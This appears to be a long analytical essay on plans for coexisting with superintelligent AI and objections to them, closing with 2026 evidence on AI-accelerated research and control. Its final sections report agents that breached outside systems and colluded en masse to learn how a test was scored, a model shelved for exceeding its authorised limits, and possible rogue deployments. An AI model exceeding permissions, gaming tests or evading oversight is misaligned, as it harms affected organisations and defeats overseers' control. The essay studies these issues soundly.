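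They also accept that an AI could use its earnings to become that powerful. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as requiring AIs to report how they use their computing power and not to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. If an AI owned property, the law could punish it by taking that property away, which is not possible now. They would not grant AIs a right to privacy, to self-improvement or to copy themselves freely. People could also deter war by preparing to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than it would hurt people.

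### Machines that care about people

Trade is a plan for machines whose alignment has partly failed. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI systems as a way to live with machines that no longer need people.

Hinton expects capable AI agents to seek survival and control, and doubts that people can keep them submissive once they are much more intelligent than we are. He gives a baby and its mother as an existing case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The mother responds to the baby's crying because she cares what happens to it.

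Maternal care differs from obedience, because a good mother won't give her toddler a knife even if the child screams for it, while an obedient assistant might help its user hurt someone. It also differs from trade, because a baby has nothing to sell. If machines cared about people in this way, people could lose their comparative advantage without being put in danger.

Hinton also argued that the instinct might last even though a superintelligence could probably rewrite itself. Most mothers, he reasoned, would refuse an offer to switch off their concern for their children, because they don't want the children to come to harm. This reasoning is sound, but it also implies that a machine with bad goals would resist correction, because an agent judges a proposed change by its current goals. The first version therefore has to be right, and Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build it.

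The machines would have to care about people themselves, not about signs of contentment, which they could produce more easily by means other than caring for people. They would have to care about everyone, whereas human mothers often favour their own children. They would also have to want people to run their own lives. Parents usually give a child more independence as the child becomes more capable, but people might never catch up with a superintelligence. A superintelligence that waited until they did before giving them independence would in practice be Tegmark's benevolent dictator.

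### Values that people and machines develop together

Hinton compares a superintelligent machine to a mother who cares about her baby from the start. Yi Zeng, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and his colleagues propose instead that machines develop their values through long interaction with people. In a 2025 paper they called this "co-alignment" and described its aim as a sustainable symbiotic society of humans and AI.

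Existing methods of alignment rely on a weaker party to supervise a stronger one. Developers can use AI assistants to help people check work too difficult for them to check alone, or train a strong model on the judgments of a weaker one and hope that it picks up the intention behind those judgments. Zeng and his colleagues doubt that either method would be adequate for superintelligence.

One proposal has two parts. The first is external oversight, in which automated systems evaluate and correct the AI in ways that people can understand, and people make the final decisions. The second is internal. The AI would develop a model of itself, use it to understand what others feel and want, and come to consider their wellbeing without being told to. A household robot with only a list of rules might fail to help an old man who falls in a way that no rule covers. The hope is that a robot with this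 internal understanding would recognize that he was in trouble and want to help.

People would adapt too. Zeng and his colleagues expect human values to keep changing, so they don't want developers to fix today's values in the machines permanently. This is an advantage over plans that require people to write down the right values in advance, because someone who did that in 1700 might have listed slavery as acceptable.

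However, the plan demands a lot of the machines. Understanding what people feel would have to lead them to act well, which it may not, since con artists also understand their victims. The machines would have to become powerful slowly enough for people to notice mistakes and respond. They would also have to influence human values only by honest means, because a very persuasive superintelligence could otherwise reach perfect agreement with people by changing what they wanted. External oversight is supposed to prevent this, but people can have the final say only if the superintelligence is willing to let them have it.

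### A balance among many systems

The fourth plan relies on having many machines, none strong enough to defeat the rest, whereas the earlier plans mostly treat machines as a single party. The science-fiction writer David Brin argued in Wired in 2023 that societies have restrained powerful people by setting them against one another, and could do the same with AI. For example, someone attacked by a clever lawyer can hire another lawyer instead of having to outwit the first. Brin proposed rewarding AI systems for exposing one another's misconduct.

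In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to consist mainly of many services with limited tasks, such as translating a text or checking a design, rather than one agent with its own plans. He argued that people could make it hard for such systems to conspire, for instance by giving them different information and having some check the others' work for faults.

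A balance between AI systems requires real differences between them. Salib and Goldstein point out that a million copies of one AI, with identical goals and the ability to coordinate, would act as a single decision-maker. A market with three popular models might therefore contain at most three independent parties, however many copies were running. Salib and Goldstein also think it plausible that the first human-level system will crowd out investment in others.

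A balance of power among machines would require that no system get far ahead, so it suits a slow takeoff much better than a fast one. The systems would also have to be unable or unwilling to make a deal at our expense, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to make one. Even without a deal, rivalry among machines would not be enough to protect us. European empires held one another in check for long periods, but this did little for the people they conquered across much of the world. At least some of the strong systems would need a reason to take our side, and that reason would have to come from trade, care or shared values. A balance can therefore support these other mechanisms but can't replace them.

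### First choice or second best

Supporters of these plans differ on whether living with superintelligence is desirable. Zeng and his colleagues treat a symbiotic society as worth pursuing for its own sake. The historian Michael Bess, in *Planet in Peril* (2022), would rather humanity held back from building the most powerful AI, and treats coexistence as a fallback.

Salib and Goldstein are closer to Bess. They say that a law against building dangerous systems until alignment improves might be wise if it were feasible, but they see political and practical barriers to it, so they ask what to do if the systems arrive anyway. Hinton belongs with them too, since he joined the call for a prohibition two months after he proposed maternal instincts. The two positions are consistent, because a person can oppose building superintelligent machines and still want safeguards in case they are built.

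The two plans can still conflict. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have rights by the time the first moderately powerful one exists. Because nobody will know exactly when that happens, they think it safer to grant rights too early than too late. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which calls for a prohibition, opposes any legal personhood for AI. A government that followed the declaration and then failed to stop superintelligence would have to rewrite its property and contract law after the dangerous systems had arrived. By then, on Salib and Goldstein's account, humans and AIs would already have a reason to attack each other.

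## Objections to coexistence

Some critics think people would not survive coexistence for long. Others accept that people might survive, but question whether they would still be free or have any say in their own future. Critics also object that planning for coexistence already concedes too much.

### Peace between unequals

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes traced peace to the rough equality of human beings. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others, so everyone has something to fear and a reason to accept common rules. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a case without that equality, in which rational creatures living among us were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought common humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we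 would owe them nothing as a matter of justice, and that they could own things only as long as we let them.

People would be weaker than a superintelligence. Salib and Goldstein's bargain applies to machines that still have something to lose in a war, so it depends on a version of Hobbes's condition.

The economist Robin Hanson suggests a reply that doesn't assume people and machines are equal. Machines would need law to deal with one another, and a machine that saw others seize human property might fear for its own. Similarly, young workers could overpower pensioners and take their savings, but doing so would weaken the rules that protect the workers' savings too.

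However, the strong can often break a rule with outsiders and keep it among themselves. American courts enforced contracts between settlers while the US government broke treaties with Native nations, and this did not make the settlers' property less secure. Hume himself wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had led them to drop all restraints of justice, "and even of humanity". Machines could distinguish themselves from humans at least as easily as settlers distinguished themselves from Native people.

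Hume's argument suggests that once machines were much more powerful than people, we would depend on their goodwill. It doesn't follow that they would harm us, since many people are kind to animals that could never retaliate. Hinton's maternal machines would have that goodwill, but a contract would not provide it.

### What comparative advantage leaves out

Comparative advantage can keep a less productive worker employed, but it doesn't guarantee a wage the worker can live on.

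| | Good A per hour | Good B per hour | Cost of making one B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 A |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 A |

The AI is better at making both goods, A and B, but it gives up 2 A for each B it makes, while the person gives up only 1 A. The person therefore specialises in B and trades it to the AI for A. The AI will never give more than 2 A for a B, because it can make one itself by giving up 2 A, so the person, who makes one B an hour, earns at most 2 A an hour.

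Now suppose the land and energy needed to keep the person alive for that hour would let the AI make another 10 A. The person would have to pay at least 10 A to outbid the AI for these resources, but earns only 2 A. The AI gains at most 1 A by hiring the person, but 10 A by taking the resources.

*On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point about horses. People still keep some for pleasure, but far fewer than before the car, and no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one. In the discussion of *What about the horses?*, a commenter adds that producing a human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while producing an AI worker takes perhaps 20 minutes.

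Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* guesses that there is roughly a one in three chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to live on within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. It argues that some essential inputs to production are scarce and hard to expand, so a large increase in machine workers would push down the value of labour. Good wages in the early years would be little reassurance, because in a simple model in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), wages grow during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines can do everything.

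The best reply, from *AGI will not make labor worthless*, is that people and AIs are less perfect substitutes than horses and engines were. People can use new technology to become more productive, and they own the AIs, so they will spend some of the gains on things people make. In the illustration, the AI pays no more than 2 A because it can make B itself. If buyers want something only a person can provide, such as a match between human footballers, the price could rise above 10 A.

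This reply depends on customers who want human work and can afford it. Most would presumably be other people, who would need income from property if wages had collapsed. The post also concedes that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough to eat. Epoch AI's forecast concerns only wages, and Epoch AI notes that people could live well on dividends, state support or charity.

Property could protect people better than work. If the person in the illustration owned the land, they could refuse the AI's 10 A and grow food. But this works only if the AI respects their ownership, and a much stronger AI might not. Trade in labour can therefore help people and machines of similar strength coexist, but it can't guarantee people's survival.

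### Selection for selfish machines

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks competition would work against machines that put people first. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, whether or not they are alive. Selfish species typically have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others, and he expects the same of AI agents.

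"Selfish" here describes what a system does, whatever its motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses the word for traits that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. An AI that helps engineers build a more intelligent successor that is harder for people to interpret has behaved selfishly, even if nobody intended any harm.

One reply is that people choose which AI systems to copy, and selective breeding can produce gentleness, as it did when people bred dogs from wolves by keeping the ones they could live with. But customers can also select for traits that harm them, as when they prefer a chatbot that flatters them. The comparison with dogs also becomes weaker as AI systems do more of the work of designing their successors, because dogs never controlled their own breeding.

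Selection needs variation, however, and a single superintelligence that copied its goals exactly would provide little. Laws can also change what succeeds. Fines, for example, can make it unprofitable for a factory to dump its waste in a river.

The competitive pressure Hendrycks describes is real, but it need not prevail. It is most troubling for Brin's and Drexler's plans, which use rivalry between machines to keep them in check, because the same rivalry could penalize any machine that held back for our sake.

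### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could become powerless without any machine rebelling. They argue that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to function. They think this need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

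In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Firms make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. If AI systems did the work, people would have less money and firms would have less reason to serve them. A firm that kept humans in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would speed up the change.

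Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Revenue from AI could have the same effect everywhere. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government with automated forces would not face that risk.

So far, a belief that destroys its followers has eventually died out with them, but machines could keep such a belief going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example of machines spreading a cultural pattern. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality called Sydney, and users posted their conversations with it online. Those posts became training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

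The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people are comfortable and perhaps rich, but they control less and less of what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than ever but remain marginal within modern states. In the absolute case, entertainment is almost free, but people can't secure necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, as Pueyo also feared.

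Problems in one area can worsen problems in others. If wages disappear and the government supports everyone, people come to depend on the state when it no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Making every machine do exactly what its owner asks would not solve the problem, since society as a whole could still drift away from what people want.

Two later papers describe parts of this process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win business while producing work that reflects human values less well, people could begin to lose influence while they still hold the jobs. According to *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a chain in which slow human institutions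 delegate more to AI, lose the ability to do the work themselves, and find it ever harder to resist further delegation.

### Whether people would let it happen

The sociological objection is that people in this story hardly fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that increases the danger but none that checks it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects more resistance this time because many of the threatened workers are highly skilled and may be better at organizing. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

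Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they think a government with advanced AI could predict and stop it. Resistance could therefore work well early on but fail later, so people would have to object while they were still fairly comfortable.

On the forum LessWrong, a sceptical reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning votes by pointing out that everyone was starving. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes corporations run by AI, similarly argues that people will keep the vote and the power to regulate AI, and can redistribute the gains to those who lose their jobs.

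One answer is that people can keep formal power but lose real influence. David Duvenaud, a co-author of Kulveit's, told Wiblin in an interview that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. English kings likewise went from absolute power to a ceremonial role.

England's kings are a poor example of losing power gradually and peacefully. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649 after a civil war, and a revolution removed James II in 1688. The aristocracy is a better example, because owning the old source of wealth didn't give aristocrats ownership of the new source. People with shares in AI companies would own the new source, but many people have no such shares. This suggests rule by a few rich humans as much as rule by machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such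 extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, is ten times more likely than a gradual loss of power.

The same post argues that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI is aligned, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. Aligned advisers could also warn people about what they were losing. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied, in the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, that even perfectly loyal advisers might fail to solve collective problems. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the co-author was unsure whether the diplomats would negotiate a way out or find cleverer ways to threaten one another.

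Delegation is harmless if people can reverse it. A town that hires a company to run its buses keeps control as long as it can change the routes or end the contract. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of getting it back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

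Kulveit and colleagues make a strong case that people would have less leverage if nobody needed their work. Their argument that the loss would be irreversible is weaker, because it assumes people would fail to act during a long period when they still had votes, property and useful jobs. The objection is still harder to dismiss than the fear of an AI revolt, because solving alignment in the usual sense would not answer it.

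### The kind master

In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of future computers: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this would be a disaster even if our owners were kind.

Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to respect the other's interests as the other understands them. It dominates even if it never interferes. A slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave, because the master could give one at any time.

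Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence would not leave us free merely by asking what we wanted and doing it. Governments do this too, but their power is compatible with freedom only because citizens can challenge and ultimately overthrow them, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. A guarantee that it would never want to hurt us would not be enough, because it would still be able to. Only a machine that was unable to act against our interests would leave us free, and he doubts that anyone could build one.

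Pettit also offers an "eyeball test" of freedom, which citizens pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence and to try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also make God's existence bad news, because God could interfere in our lives as he chose and we could not remove him. People who value freedom but would be glad if God existed must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free.

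Luck imagines a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity, and people set out to destroy every alien civilization that might become a threat. A superintelligence that can never act against human interests would fail to stop them, but one that can act against those interests would stop them. The second superintelligence dominates people, but Luck thinks the future with it is better. He also notes that parents dominate their children, and that children would lose the care they need if parents had no such power.

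These examples show that it can be good for someone to have the power to stop us, but not that anyone should have unlimited power over us. A constitutional court can strike down a law without being able to run every household, and parents lose their power over most children as they grow up. The comparison with God also leaves out that people don't decide whether God exists, whereas a company would build the superintelligence. We could trust its goodness only as far as we trusted the engineers who built it. Luck himself is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

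Domination comes in degrees and is not the worst thing that can happen. Countries without nuclear weapons are partly at the mercy of those that have them, and their people still live good lives. Sparrow gives a good reason not to build a superintelligence, even a kind one. If one already existed, his argument would do little to show that extinction was better than being its pet, and he allows that there may be circumstances in which people should accept that status.

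### What ants could ask of humans

Even if a superintelligence were willing to do what people asked, Conitzer doubts in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that we would know what to ask for, because its options might include things we could not imagine. He illustrates this with seven short memoirs, written as if by humans whom ants had somehow aligned with the ants' interests.

| What the humans may do | What happens |
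| --- | --- |
| Carry out tasks that ants understand | They build bridges and spear anteaters, but know nothing about disease when one kills the colonies |
| Whatever makes them feel they are defending ants | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies so that they can kill them |
| Study the world, but act only as before | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
| Tell the ants what they have learned | They can report where food is, but can't explain infection |
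| Take only actions that ants would recognize | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the anthill unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants, which can never leave Earth |
| Whatever ants would want if they understood | A council debates the matter and has some ants sent off at close to the speed of light |

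Humans can save the ants from the fungus only by going beyond the ants' own concepts, and then they are relying on their own judgement of what is good for ants. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand such choices would no longer be much like an ant.

Conitzer considers whether researchers have a smaller gap between AI and people in mind. An AI might understand every subject as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study, and people could then still follow its reasoning with help. He doubts that human understanding can reach that far, since people still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. He also suggests that an AI could be very dangerous because of its speed or a few special abilities, without being as far above us as we are above ants. Current alignment research may be more useful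 for such systems.

People have an important advantage over ants because they can make general requests. A patient can ask a doctor for a cure and an account of the side effects without understanding the drug. People could likewise ask a superintelligence to prevent diseases they had never heard of, explain its plans as well as it could, and stop when told to. This would deal with the fungus. It would not help with a choice for which we had no concepts, so we might miss great benefits.

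Conitzer thinks the answer also depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them, and we might feel safer in its hands. But he adds that the right thing might be to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a society of lizards. He suggests aligning a superintelligence really well could require solving every problem in philosophy.

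His thought experiment raises more concern about the quality of coexistence than about human survival. The ants survive in the sixth memoir, and he acknowledges that people might settle for something similar. The problem is more serious for the plan by Zeng and his colleagues, in which people and machines develop values together, because ants could contribute almost nothing to such a discussion.

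### Whether planning for coexistence is giving up

Sparrow complains that many people who write about dangerous AI seem to believe that anything that can be invented will be, and then discuss how to make the machines friendly instead of whether to build them. He points out that nobody worries about genetically modified, superintelligent tapirs displacing us, although creating them looks no more impossible than building such machines.

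Jedlička uses an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Discussions of coexistence are mostly about life on the other side of the door, and readers can forget that the decision has not yet been made. Forgetting this matters if, as Fisher and Severini argue, believing that AGI is inevitable helps make it inevitable.

Preparing for superintelligence doesn't mean accepting it. Hinton, for example, supports both prohibiting it and designing machines with maternal instincts. Whether anyone can stop it from being built is a separate question, which the two sides can't settle by accusing each other of defeatism or denial.

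The charge has more force against preparations that would make a later ban harder to impose. Research into whether a machine cares about people can continue during a ban, but giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts would create business partners, creditors and employees who would lose money if a ban came later. Jedlička expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a political bloc to defend it. Supporters of coexistence who say it is only a fallback should therefore be wary of granting these rights early.

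### Which objections reach every arrangement

Three of these objections, those from equality, disempowerment and domination, apply wherever machines are vastly more capable than people, even in Tegmark's scenario of an enslaved god. The god's captors would have to outwit it for as long as they held it. If it stayed obedient, most people could still lose their economic and political leverage, and whoever controlled it would dominate everyone else. All three objections arise because most people could not enforce the terms on which they lived.

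The other objections are narrower. The limits of comparative advantage matter to people who expect to earn a living from work, and selection matters most where many machines compete. Conitzer's problem arises only if there is an enormous gap in understanding. The charge of resignation is about why and how people plan for coexistence, so it doesn't show that any arrangement would fail.

Even the three general objections don't prove that people would die out. Someone who is dominated and powerless can still live a long, pleasant life, which some may find acceptable. According to Luck, Steve Wozniak said in 2015 that we want to be "the family pet" and have someone take care of us all the time, though ten years later he signed the call for a prohibition.

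All three objections weaken as the gap in capability between machines and people narrows. Machines only somewhat more capable than people might still need human workers, have reason to avoid war and have to answer to human courts. People who want coexistence on fair terms therefore have a strong reason to keep the gap small for as long as they can, which brings them close to those who want to slow AI development.

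## Evidence on whether a singularity is under way and controllable

How long people can keep the gap between themselves and machines small depends partly on whether AI already speeds up its own development. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that help design better machines, and AI companies now use their models this way every day. It is less clear how much this helps, whether each improvement speeds up the next, and whether the resulting systems stay within the limits people set. Most of the evidence dates from 2026, and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

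### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said on 17 September 2026 that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

The rise is striking, but it measures how much of the work AI does, not how fast the work goes. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would take 74% as long, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. In the same month, Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's progress.

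In August, Anthropic had similarly described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", in a public report on the risks of its models. Anthropic was less sure in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above two plausible. A reader of the public version could easily have assumed a figure well below two.

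These figures support the argument for pacing, which is that safety work may run out of time. They also weaken the claim that machine self-improvement is fantasy. But a company that rates its own progress chooses what to count and publish, so it matters that outsiders have since checked some of the figures.

### An outside estimate

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

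METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and said the true multiple could be closer to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the data in other reasonable ways. Including every developer's models brought the figure down to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier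 models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and without it the pace would have been 1.2. AI would then have multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, not counting whatever help it already gave before October 2025. METR's estimate is therefore compatible, though narrowly, with Anthropic's September statement that AI had not doubled its progress.

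Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains in informal polls. Users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a similar survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and judged that the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report was not adequately supported by the report.

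Even if the employees were right, the company would not necessarily be moving 12 times as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't change the other 45%, the work would take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the time it used to, so the company would go only about twice as fast. If AI did that 55% instantly, the company would still go only about 2.2 times as fast. The work that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to run, would increasingly limit the company's speed.

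METR listed reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

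Outsiders cannot fully check the work, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said revealing the causes of the speed-up would harm the company commercially and show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised further analysis from Anthropic.

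METR judged that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is a good reason to want outside inspectors, whether one thinks a singularity should be prohibited, feared or lived with.

### Acceleration without a runaway loop

AI progress can accelerate without AI improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well straight and upward-bending curves predicted later results on four measures of capability, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that technique, and such an invention can raise the pace of progress once without raising it again.

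METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

In September, before METR published its estimate, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. A loop is self-sustaining if each new generation of AI helps enough to keep progress accelerating, even when a company adds no staff or chips. METR's estimate is consistent with that judgement, because a company can double its pace and then continue at the new pace without accelerating further.

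Suppose a certain amount of progress used to take 12 months and now takes six. If the next step takes three months and the one after that six weeks, progress is in a runaway loop. If both take six months, AI has doubled the pace but isn't increasing it further. Both cases start with the same two numbers, so we can't tell them apart from one doubling. Nor does one doubling refute Thorstad's argument about diminishing returns, which concerns the later steps.

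Some weak signs suggest that the pace is still rising. Anthropic had put its own acceleration at about 1.7 in a document accompanying its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models rule out a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, which would still be a possible reading of the released models alone. He adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

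Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help, less than a year away. He admits the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit bottlenecks. A paper on the intelligence explosion, published by 22 researchers on 28 September, is more cautious about dates. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, it mentions tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but the target isn't evidence that it can build one by then.

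Repeating METR's measurement in a year, on the same index, would be more informative than any of these forecasts. If the pace were three or four times the old one, without faster growth in staff or chips, that should persuade most people who doubt an intelligence explosion. If the pace stayed near twice the old one while Claude's share of the research rose from 26% to most of it, people who expect an explosion should doubt that AI research can keep accelerating itself, because AI would be doing much more of the work without speeding it up further.

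### Agents that exceeded their permissions

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, such as running programs or sending messages. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems without permission.

OpenAI found that a large group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July during a test of their computer security skills. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September.

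After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training a system to succeed can give it goals its makers never chose. It gives less support to their prediction of human extinction, since wanting a good score is very different from wanting to get rid of people.

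The attack is also evidence against Brin's and Drexler's plans to have AI systems check one another, because more than half of the agents worked together on something their makers had not authorised. The agents were probably too similar to be a fair test, since Brin and Drexler want real differences between the systems. But companies run many similar agents, so a balance among them would not arise by itself.

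Then, in late September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI dropped the release because the model had not reliably stayed within what people had authorised it to do in internal tests. A working safety process should catch such a problem before release, as OpenAI's did, but the company had still built a capable model that it could not make reliably respect its limits.

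Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that by 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6.1. That is encouraging if it passed the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. The release alone doesn't show this, because a company can also release a model after changing its tests or accepting more risk.

### Evidence of control

An earlier warning came from METR, which studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge. METR did not claim that any had done so.

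Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as low for the models it had in mid-July, and METR agreed. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

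The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. A low rating may also reflect either that a model reliably does what people want or that it isn't yet able to do enormous harm. Only the first kind of safety could last as models improve. The rating covers only the models of mid-July, and Anthropic finished training two more between August and October, according to The Indian Express.

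The known incidents give each side some support. Supporters of a ban can say that developers have repeatedly failed to keep today's systems within bounds, so they shouldn't build much stronger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider AI a normal technology, can reply that some failures came from badly prepared tests, that people caught the failures, and that engineers learn from accidents. Both are right about present systems, but they disagree about whether the lessons will still work on a system too strong for anyone to stop after a mistake.

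It would be useful for independent testers to give successive models the same tasks and record how often each model exceeds its permissions. A rising rate would mean that developers were losing control well before superintelligence. If the rate fell steadily as models became more capable, that would strengthen the case for coexistence and continued development, and supporters of a ban would have to explain why the trend should reverse. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a system might behave well only because it recognised the tests, so the rate would also have to fall in ordinary use and in tests that the models couldn't recognise.

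### The Riemann proof

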